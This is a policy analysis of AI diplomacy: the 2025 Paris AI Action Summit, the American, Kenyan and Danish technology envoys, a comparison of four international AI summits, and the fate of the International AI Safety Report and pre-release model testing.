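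It is less clear that the summit itself did so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had come to Paris hoping the Bletchley process would continue, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the discussion of present harms was "notably muted" too. Participating organisations had to arrange their own presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. He reported that delegates heard in the opening address that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction. He was a disappointed participant, but CSIS also found that talk of safety had moved to the side events, and that civil society groups enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

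It is hard to tell how far Bouverot was responsible for the shift. She said the organisers had followed a change in the global conversation, not caused it. CSIS attributes the optimistic message to Macron, whom she represented and who gave the main speech. She could have argued or resigned if she disagreed with it, but nothing she said in public suggests that she disagreed.

### A statement without the United States or Britain

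More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. The final statement was ready before they arrived. The EU's member states unanimously endorsed it on the evening of 6 February in a vote by correspondence that organisers had to extend twice, according to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that everyone was discussing a leaked copy by the first morning of the summit.

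The Prime Minister of Canada published the full text with its signatories. They affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce the gap between countries
- keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation and avoiding concentrated markets
- using AI in ways that are good for workers
- making it sustainable "for people and the planet"
- co-ordinating international governance

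In the short paragraph on safety, the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They promised only to keep working on transparency and on the risks of AI to reliable information. At Bletchley, many of the same governments, including China, France and India, had recognised a potential for catastrophic harm, but they did not repeat this in Paris.

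The Canadian list of signatories has 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ because the president's office said that more countries might still join, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported. Climate Action, which organises environmental conferences, later counted 61 countries and the two unions. On any count, about twice as many governments signed as at Bletchley, many of them from Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe. That was an achievement for a host that wanted to include them, though it was easier because the text required so little of them.

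The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following President Trump. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

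Britain's point about national security is fair, since the text doesn't mention it. But it was a better reason to ask for a stronger paragraph in January, which Britain may well have done, than to refuse to sign in February. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not rejecting the French process as a whole.

The American government gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. JD Vance, the vice president, told the summit that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a Times report that the United States had asked for a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United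 Nations. If so, the French negotiators gave way on existential risk but kept the references to the environment and the United Nations.

The missing American and British signatures mattered especially because most of the companies trying to build the most advanced AI were in those two countries, as were the government institutes with the most experience of testing their models. China's signature partly made up for this. Even so, some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of proposing an end to the summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the UN and elsewhere.

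### A foundation and a coalition

Bouverot wanted the summit to produce more than a text. She told the French deputies to expect two concrete initiatives: a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI.

The foundation, Current AI, began with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, Kahn reported. It would pay for public datasets, open-source tools, small models for particular uses, and audits of AI systems. Tisné argued that a shortage of data was holding back public projects more than a shortage of computing power, because governments own much of the most useful data and few outsiders have access to it. He also saw a diplomatic opening, telling Kahn that countries other than the United States and China were "more in the same boat" than they thought.

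Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names seven core partners: the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. Nine countries backed the partnership: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Bouverot had expected partner governments to provide half the money, and companies and philanthropies a quarter each. The launch announcement did not give any funder's share, and France was the only government among the core partners. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) differs slightly on membership, listing India as a founder but not Switzerland. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported in 2026 that the foundation had only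 just started spending.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI grew faster, partly because joining it costs nothing. France set it up with the UN's telecommunications agency and its environment programme, UNEP. At the launch, UNEP announced more than 100 partners, including 37 technology companies, eleven countries and five international organisations. By 2026 the coalition had about 220 members and the support of 23 countries and international organisations. It described itself as an informal network with no legal existence and no financial commitment. Its members have worked on standards for measuring AI's energy use, compiled a public collection of projects, and prepared a guide for governments that buy AI systems. The coalition's *Members & Supporters* lists Britain among the government supporters, alongside Germany, India, Kenya and South Korea.

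Both bodies gave governments a way to keep working together after the summit, which Bletchley had done mainly through the scientific report. Neither body has much to do with preventing serious harm from frontier AI. Current AI's interest in auditing and transparency comes closest, but its programme is mostly about access.

### From one summit to AI in general

Unlike Clifford, Bouverot stayed on after the summit. In May 2025, members of a French think tank received her as special envoy for the AI Action Summit and discussed its results and what should follow with her, according to Renaissance Numérique's *OFF-The-Record Meeting” with Anne Bouverot* (2025). Les Rencontres Économiques' *Anne BOUVEROT* still gives her that title for an economics conference in July, five months after the summit.

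By the autumn she was the president's special envoy for AI. As envoy, she called for protecting children from AI around the time of a London conference in October, according to Context's *Act now to shield children from AI, says French envoy*. On 6 November in New Delhi, she said 2026 would be the year of French-Indian innovation, according to Lokmat Times' *2026 will be year of French-Indian innovation* (2025). She also became one of two chairs of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs.

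The envoy continued her work at the Delhi summit in February 2026. France and India co-chaired its working group on resilience and efficiency, and used it to launch a competition for shrinking AI models so that they need less energy. In her speech, which appears in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she announced an open hardware tool for translation that Current AI was developing with Bhashini, an Indian language project. India had announced in Paris that it would host the next summit. Because she stayed on after Paris, Indian officials could spend the following year dealing with someone who already knew the issues and the people involved.

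Most of the speech, though, was about relations between France and India. Bouverot praised an application at a Delhi hospital that checks patients' coughs for early signs of tuberculosis, an agreement on sharing health data across borders, and a week of exchanges between French and Indian researchers. Near the end, she turned to safety, discussing age checks and cyberbullying, and said that protecting children was a priority for Macron. She did not mention testing frontier models or what had become of the Seoul commitments, which in 2024 she had wanted to review.

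An envoy without a fixed end date can follow up on earlier promises, but can also drop them when the interests of the leader they represent change. While Anne Bouverot's title referred to the summit, anyone could compare its results with its aims, but her later remit, "artificial intelligence", is too broad for that. French priorities shifted again in November 2026, when Macron promoted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration about outside testing and alerts after serious incidents. The programme of a 2026 conference in Japan, Tokyo Forum's *Anne BOUVEROT*, still listed her as the president's special envoy. Her mandate depends on a president whose term ends in May 2027.

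## How have the United States, Kenya and Denmark used technology envoys on AI?

Clifford, Black and Bouverot each started with a summit to prepare, but the United States, Kenya and Denmark have appointed envoys for technology in general, so AI safety is at most one part of these envoys' work. Seth Center ran a small office in the US State Department from January 2023, Philip Thigo has worked for Kenya's president since 2024, and Denmark has had a technology ambassador since 2017.

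### An American office for technology rivalry

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, first proposed a technology envoy's office in October 2021, according to FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*. The office opened on 3 January 2023. The State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) gave as the reason that new technologies had become integral to American foreign policy. Rivalry with China was another reason. The National's *US State Department looks to bolster tech diplomacy* (2023) mentioned the new office alongside a $52.7 billion semiconductor manufacturing programme, which the White House considered crucial to countering China.

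The office dealt with AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Its mission statement, in the State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, begins with furthering American "competitive advantages", then turns to co-operation with allies, and does not mention safety. Center did work on AI safety, but foreign officials could see from the statement that safety was not the office's main purpose.

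Unlike Clifford and Bouverot, Center came from government and think tanks. According to Constellation Research's *Seth Center*, he had a doctorate, had worked as a historian for the State Department and the White House, and had led the writing of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. He ran the new office first as deputy envoy and later as acting envoy.

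Center's rank was modest. His office belonged to the secretary of state's own part of the department, but GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that it reported to the deputy secretary through Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador-at-large for cyberspace. That put Center three steps below Blinken and four below the president. Fick, who had Senate confirmation and a bureau with 92 positions, also attended the Bletchley summit, as he told a Senate committee two weeks later (Fick 2023, *Statement for the Record*).

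Much of the office's coalition work was drafting and negotiating. Daniel Remler, a policy adviser, led its work on AI, according to CNAS's *Daniel Remler*. Johns Hopkins' *Lessons in AI Diplomacy* (2026) says he negotiated for the United States on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and on the communiqués of the AI summits, but it is a notice for a talk by Remler and Center, not a neutral assessment. Fick told senators that the G7 code drew heavily on voluntary promises companies had made to the White House, and that the department was trying to get more companies and countries to adopt both.

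### The United Nations resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States had proposed it, and President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it a historic step (White House, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The resolution encourages countries to promote safe and trustworthy AI, to respect human rights when they use it and to share its benefits more widely. It is not binding and sets no rules for developers.

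Center's known part in this was small. He confirmed in February that the United States was taking part in the effort and said the resolution would help bring more countries into the discussion of AI standards, according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'* (2024). He also argued that governments could discuss AI risks with China despite sanctions and political tension.

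Diplomats at the United Nations did most of the persuading. VOA (2024), the American government's broadcaster, reported more than three months of negotiation with 120 countries and 123 eventual co-sponsors, including China. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) credited China's support to Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, who had worked on it since December. Developing countries obtained new wording on threats to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband. Center's office probably helped with the substance, since it led on AI inside the department. But a resident ambassador could recruit co-sponsors more easily, because almost every government she needed had a mission in New York.

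### Geneva, May 2024

Center had a larger role in the first official talks on AI between the United States and China. The talks followed a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Center and Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council staff, led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024).

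Sending both men made sense because Center's position gave the Chinese little reason to think he could reach the president, while Chhabra worked in the White House.

China's chair, by contrast, was Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Officials from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office also attended. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington and only secondarily as about AI safety.

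American officials said before the meeting that their policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). Two years later, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. The article quotes no Chinese official, and Remler is the only participant it names. Singer (2026) similarly wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

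The two sides issued no joint statement and made no decisions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that nobody had expected either, and that both governments said they were satisfied to have talked. Singer judged that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

Clifford had received a warmer welcome in Beijing the previous autumn, but Britain was asking China to sign a general text and was not the one restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought Xi and his foreign minister had sincerely wanted the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

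A more senior envoy would have met the same obstacle. China wanted to discuss chips, and neither Center nor Chhabra had permission to bargain over them. The Geneva talks are therefore weak evidence about Center's skill as a negotiator. Singer notes that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 and thinks it should reject such a deal again.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The leaders deserve most of the credit, but the Geneva talks may have helped a little, because a nuclear war started by a computer was one of the few dangers both delegations had said they wanted to prevent.

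### After January 2025

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue with China, but found the administration uninterested. Official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years, according to Jewish World Review, before the two governments said in 2026 that they would resume them.

The envoy's office did not last that long. Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, announced a reorganisation of the department in April 2025. The plan was to abolish the office and give its work to the cyber bureau, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. On 11 July the department fired all five of the office's civil servants, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although some career diplomats remained for the time being. It also dismissed staff that day from the cyber bureau, which it was splitting up. One official told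 FedScoop that most of the subject experts who might have moved to the bureau had lost their jobs.

The department said many of the offices it was closing were outdated or duplicated one another. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked for the envoy, partly agreed because she had seen several offices doing similar work on science and technology. But she objected that the White House could not carry out its own AI policy abroad without people to do it.

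AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, listed thirteen special envoys and similar posts on 3 February 2026. They included envoys for Greenland and for the United Kingdom, but none for critical and emerging technology. Nine days later, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a new UN scientific panel on AI, according to AP (2026). Two years earlier, the United States had persuaded more than 120 countries to sponsor its own resolution on AI. The loss of one small office does not explain that change, and anyone still in Center's post would have had to defend the vote.

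The State Department has since opened a Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose tasks include countering the use of AI as a weapon by Iran, China, Russia and others, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. The bureau is permanent and works on issues close to AI safety, but its purpose is defence against adversaries, while the 2024 talks were an attempt to find common ground with China.

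### Kenya's envoy and the seats he holds

Kenya has no company that develops frontier AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 before it had a technology envoy, so it did not need one to join a broad statement. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as technology envoy in March 2024, making Kenya the first African country with such a post, according to Opoku in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Thigo works in the Office of the President, which gives him much more direct access to his president than Center had to his.

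Thigo's mandate is also wider than Center's because, like Bouverot, he promotes industry at home as well as working as a diplomat. The *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) of Kenya's Office of the Special Envoy on Technology describes a meeting with the trade and investment minister about helping start-ups grow and finding Kenyan capital for technology firms. The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* credits Thigo with leading work on the country's first AI strategy.

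The UN Secretary-General appointed Thigo to the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, according to Apolitical's *The Government AI 100* (2026), five months before Ruto made him an envoy. He had also set up the African branch of an American business school, according to ECOSOC's *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025). Ruto therefore gave an official title to someone who already had a UN advisory role. This was a sensible step that required little spending or effort from a government with few AI specialists to send abroad.

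In September 2024 the advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly approved both the following August after Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Thigo was one of several dozen members of the body, so he can claim little more than a share in the proposals.

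The Kenyan newspaper The Standard says that Thigo played a key role in the adoption of the UN's first resolution on AI. He may have helped in some other capacity, but he had been envoy for three weeks at most when the General Assembly adopted it, and negotiations had begun before Christmas.

After his appointment, Thigo gained a seat in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI models. The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with nine governments and the European Commission. Kenya was the only African member and had no testing institute of its own. But membership was also open to "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety, according to the launch text reproduced in Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024), so an envoy's office could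 qualify. Thigo represented Kenya in person, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

Kenya gave the network its only member that was not a rich country, and in return it could speak at a meeting where officials were deciding what AI safety testing should cover. In Apolitical's *Who gets to build AI*, Thigo said that discussions of safety are too often about geopolitics and leave people out, and that his team used the network to explain what safety and inclusion mean in its own context. Kenya can tell the other members which harms they are overlooking, but it depends on them to measure those harms because an envoy's office cannot test a frontier model.

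In 2026 Thigo met Dario Amodei and Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic in Silicon Valley to discuss partnerships for using frontier AI responsibly in Kenya and perhaps elsewhere in Africa, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Kelly had directed the American AI Safety Institute at the time of the San Francisco meeting, so Thigo probably already knew her. That year Kenya also won the right to host the fourth international summit on military AI, the first in Africa, according to Nyambura's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*.

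In September 2026, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported that Kenya would lead African work on AI safety. Thigo said that discussions had gained momentum after Ruto and Emmanuel Macron held a session on AI safety at a France-Africa summit in Nairobi. An envoy can prepare such a session, but the invitation to a head of state has to come from a president.

African governments may mean something different by "AI safety" than the British organisers did at Bletchley. In a radio interview that August, Thigo named three main risks: people handing their thinking over to machines, harm to children, and exclusion. He said in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that Kenyans were "outsourcing our lives and our brains". He did not list loss of human control over an advanced model or help for someone building a biological weapon. An African coalition on his three risks could be valuable,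 but it would do little to restrain the companies that build frontier models.

Most accounts of Thigo's work come from official biographies, friendly commentary and award announcements, whose writers had little reason to look for failures. His memberships and meetings are easy to confirm, but it is much harder to tell whether any government or company changed a policy because of him.

### Denmark's ambassador to an industry

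Thigo's office calls its newsletter "TechPlomacy", a word Danish diplomats coined for their own programme. In 2017, Denmark became the first country to send an ambassador to Silicon Valley, according to Euronews. Casper Klynge was the first to hold the post. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, who had worked at the World Economic Forum, succeeded him and was tasked with renewing the original mandate, a Danish diplomat told FST Government.

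Denmark's technology ambassador represents the country to the global technology industry and in international forums on new technologies, according to the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Meet the Ambassador*. The post belongs to the ordinary foreign service, so it is not strictly a special envoy's post, but the ambassador deals with companies the way other ambassadors deal with a host government. The ministry's *Team* lists career diplomats, technology experts, entrepreneurs, security professionals and students in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing.

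Denmark wants technology companies to accept responsibilities in proportion to their size and influence. Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* summarises the country's three priorities as responsible and democratic technology, Denmark's own security, and international rules based on human rights. In *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023), the ambassador discussed how to regulate AI, serve people who speak small languages, and pay for journalism. A year later she told Euronews that technology should help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

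Denmark's ambassador post has produced few visible results on frontier AI safety. Denmark was not among the 28 countries at Bletchley or the founding members of the network of AI safety institutes. The European Commission took part in both, and Denmark helps make the EU's AI laws, which probably gives it more influence over AI companies than an ambassador in California could. Kenya has no such bloc to represent it on AI, so it had a stronger reason to seek its own seat.

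Denmark has shown it can build coalitions on other technology issues. It worked with the United States on the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy, which GAO describes as an effort to protect free speech online from authoritarian governments. A similar effort on AI safety would benefit from an office close to the developers, but Denmark would also need staff who could use what the companies told them, as Britain's taskforce could.

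| Post | Principal | Length | Subject | Staff | One documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Secretary of state, through the cyber ambassador and the deputy secretary | Office opened January 2023; staff dismissed July 2025 | AI, biotechnology and quantum technology | Five civil servants and some career diplomats in 2025 | Joint leadership of the Geneva talks, which ended without agreement |
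| Kenya's special envoy on technology | President | Since March 2024 | Technology diplomacy, investment and AI policy | A team in the Office of the President | Founding seat in the network of AI safety institutes |
| Denmark's technology ambassador | Foreign minister | Since 2017, with a change of ambassador | Technology companies and international rules | Diplomats and technology specialists in Copenhagen and abroad | Danish work on the Copenhagen Pledge, shared with the rest of the ministry |

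In 2024, a government that wanted to discuss AI with the United States could approach the White House, the Department of Commerce, Fick or the mission to the UN as well as the envoy. Kenya's seat in the network of AI safety institutes depends on Thigo's office, so closing that office would harm Kenya much more than losing the envoy would harm the United States.

The American envoy had more to offer other governments, but his country's disputes also complicated his talks with them. Thigo meets less suspicion because Kenya does not restrict any country's supply of chips. But he has nothing to withhold if a company or a larger country ignores him, so he must rely on being useful or on others wanting an African member.

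Kenya has also tied much of its standing on AI to two people, its envoy and President Ruto, who faces an election in August 2027. Denmark took less of a risk because its post belongs to the foreign ministry, which appointed another ambassador when Klynge left.

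## How much of what was agreed can be credited to the envoys?

Most of the evidence about AI envoys comes from the envoys themselves or from people who worked with them. Clifford described the Bletchley summit to MPs six days after it ended, alongside a senior official from the technology department. Bouverot explained her plans to the French parliament before their results were known. Both are useful witnesses, but both had reason to emphasize what was going well. Few officials from the governments the envoys were trying to persuade have explained publicly why their governments signed.

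Leaders, ministers and civil servants also worked on the same texts, so even a modest envoy would find it hard to separate out their own share. Clifford said "we" about almost every decision he described to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said "we" invited the nine companies, judged early on that China did not belong in the testing talks, and wanted Yoshua Bengio as chair of the scientific report. He used "I" for one part of the preparations, saying "I did a lot of work with the Chinese Government".

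No one can rerun the Bletchley summit without Clifford and Black to see what would change. Comparing summits to isolate the envoys' effect is also hard, because there have been only four. Between the first and the fourth, the United States changed presidents, AI models became far more capable and each new host chose a different subject.

### Four tests

Four questions can still narrow down the answer:

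- Did the result go beyond what people expected beforehand?
- Does a particular decision lead back to the envoy, and not to a leader, a minister or the permanent staff?
- Did similar meetings without an envoy do as well?
- Did the result last?

None of these tests is conclusive. A host can lower expectations on purpose, and an agreement may last because of the staff who look after it rather than the envoy who negotiated it. The second test is the most direct, but outsiders can seldom apply it because negotiators keep their discussions private. An envoy who does well on several tests has a better claim to credit than an envoy who does well on only one.

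### Bletchley and what people expected of it

Clifford told MPs that in the summer of 2023 the organisers "probably would have" been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He put the declaration, the scientific report, the testing agreement and the two further summits at the upper end of what they had hoped for.

He was recalling those hopes after a success, so they are less reliable than a forecast made before the summit. But officials from four countries had complained beforehand that the plans were vague, and two days before the summit Chatham House still thought China might withdraw. China's signature therefore surprised people who had no interest in praising the organisers, and it is the main reason Bletchley passes the first test.

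This is evidence that the summit did well, but it is weaker evidence that the envoys were responsible. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, credited Sunak and the UK with starting a conversation among governments. Sunak decided to hold the summit and to invite China, and he kept to the invitation when members of his own party objected. The two representatives then had to put those decisions into practice.

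Credit for the short gap before the next summit is harder to assign. Clifford said the push to hold it after six months came from a fear that the scientific report would be out of date by the time 28 countries had agreed on it. He did not say who had the idea of a six-month gap.

### Seoul, where ministries took over

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Clifford had returned to his firm. Accounts of it mention leaders and ministers but no envoy. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak co-chaired an online leaders' session, as Yang reported in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (2024). South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, spoke for the hosts after the ministers' session, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. Michelle Donelan, who had launched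 the formal talks before Bletchley, again spoke for Britain.

Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). These were the same ten countries that had joined Sunak's closed session with the companies at Bletchley. The UK government announced that they had also agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes. The Independent reported that 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how a company will deal with particular risks from its models.

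In the ministerial statement, governments agreed to work out when a risk from AI becomes "severe". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) adds models that find ways to evade human oversight. The ministers wanted proposals for these thresholds in time for the French summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* criticised the statement as unspecific. The statement did leave the thresholds undefined, but the ministers had set a subject and a date, which made their promise easier to check than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

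Governments did not keep their commitment on thresholds, as the statement they signed in Paris contains none. The companies did better, although unevenly. By the end of 2025, the number with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in a year, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked. The network of institutes first met in November 2024.

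Seoul therefore produced more specific promises than Bletchley even though it had no envoy. But China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join the Seoul agreement, although its officials attended the ministers' session, MLex reported. Brazil, which had also signed at Bletchley, is missing from the list of countries in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), while Mexico and New Zealand appear on it. Perhaps China stayed out because nobody did in 2024 what Clifford had done in Beijing the year before. But the Seoul text also committed its signatories to more, and Clifford thought China had become less willing to talk as its confidence in its own AI recovered.

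The comparison with Seoul is also imperfect, because the Korean hosts inherited a date, a guest list and a half-finished scientific report. Emran Mian, the official who appeared with Clifford, told MPs that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by hosting first. Seoul is good evidence that ministries can continue a process like this, but weaker evidence that they could have started it in two months.

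### Delhi, with the most signatures

India's electronics and information technology ministry organised the fourth summit, in February 2026, under Ashwini Vaishnaw, who was also minister for railways and for broadcasting. Foreign officials, including Bouverot, helped run the summit's working groups. Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards, bringing the total to 91 signatories.

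MeriTalk reported that the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all signed. Britain and the same American administration had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Judged only by the number of signatories, a ministry without a special envoy did better than Clifford and Black or Bouverot.

However, governments gave up very little by signing. The declaration is not binding, and "secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven broad headings, which range from wider access to AI to its use in science. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments", and noted that the declaration came out late on Saturday, although most people had expected it on Friday. Bargaining was evidently still going on, but it is hard to see what any government could have lost.

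An ordinary ambassador led the effort that won the UN's first resolution on AI 123 co-sponsors, so a government doesn't need an envoy to get many countries to back a general text. A better comparison would be between two demanding texts, one with an envoy and one without, but no AI summit has yet asked a wide group of countries to sign anything demanding.

| Summit | Who prepared it | Signatories of the main texts | United States and China | Commitment that can be checked | What came of it |
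|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Two prime minister's representatives and the British technology department | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Both signed | None in the declaration; ministers separately agreed on a scientific report | Two full editions of the report; voluntary testing of models; a continuing series of summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korean and British ministries and leaders | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU. Safety frameworks: 16 companies | The United States signed; China did not | Yes: company frameworks, and proposals for risk thresholds by the next summit | A network of institutes and more company frameworks; no thresholds in the Paris statement |
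| Paris, February 2025 | A special envoy, a secretariat and working groups | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission; a few more later | China signed; the United States did not | None on safety | A foundation and a coalition on AI's environmental effects |
| Delhi, February 2026 | India's information technology ministry and international working groups | 86 countries and two organisations; 91 signatories later | Both signed | Broad principles, none binding | Three more signatories; the next summit goes to Geneva |

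### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report has lasted best of everything governments agreed at Bletchley. Bengio's group had an interim version ready for Seoul and published the first full edition in January 2025. AI then changed too quickly for a yearly schedule, so the group issued two short updates that autumn. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio describes the first update as a bridge to the next edition. That edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

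In that edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still trace their mandate to the leaders at Bletchley. Its advisory panel had representatives from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 29 were all the Bletchley countries except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. American officials had backed the first edition, and they commented on drafts of the second but then declined to endorse it.

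China's place on the panel is especially valuable because China had signed nothing in Seoul. Clifford had expected this format to suit every country, whether or not it had its own AI companies, and he was mostly right.

Other experts have begun to build on the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 researchers and other participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, takes its definition of an AI system from the report. Bengio also became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary findings that July, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). To avoid duplicating that panel's work, Bengio's group narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy and copyright. It is much harder to name a law that a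 government passed because of the report. The report contains no policy recommendations, so governments have nothing specific to adopt from it.

The envoys contributed less to this than it seems. Mian told MPs that officials had got to know Bengio through the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce, which its chair, Ian Hogarth, had built up over the previous months. Hogarth was another outsider on a temporary appointment, but his job was to bring scientists into government, not to negotiate with other countries. Clifford and Black helped persuade 28 governments to support the idea. Bengio, the writers and a secretariat then did the work. For the 2026 edition, the secretariat had nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

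### Testing before release

Three developers had promised the taskforce access before Clifford arrived in the department, and the summit raised that number to nine. Clifford told MPs that commercial pressure could undermine this kind of testing. He said OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but each extra month of testing would now delay a product's release.

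The first well-known failure of the kind he had feared came in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving the British institute access beforehand. Fortune (2025) reported that in August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by not publishing key safety information with the model. The lawmakers could cite a specific promise because the companies in Seoul had agreed to report publicly on their models' risks, while the Bletchley text contained no commitment that definite.

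A more serious interruption came from the American government, whose officials took a growing part during 2026 in deciding when companies could release new models. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess what it could do, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Then, in September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the British institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

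Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get the two companies' next models either. The White House wanted American officials to review the models first "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 11 October the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, and the developers could again share models with Britain before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

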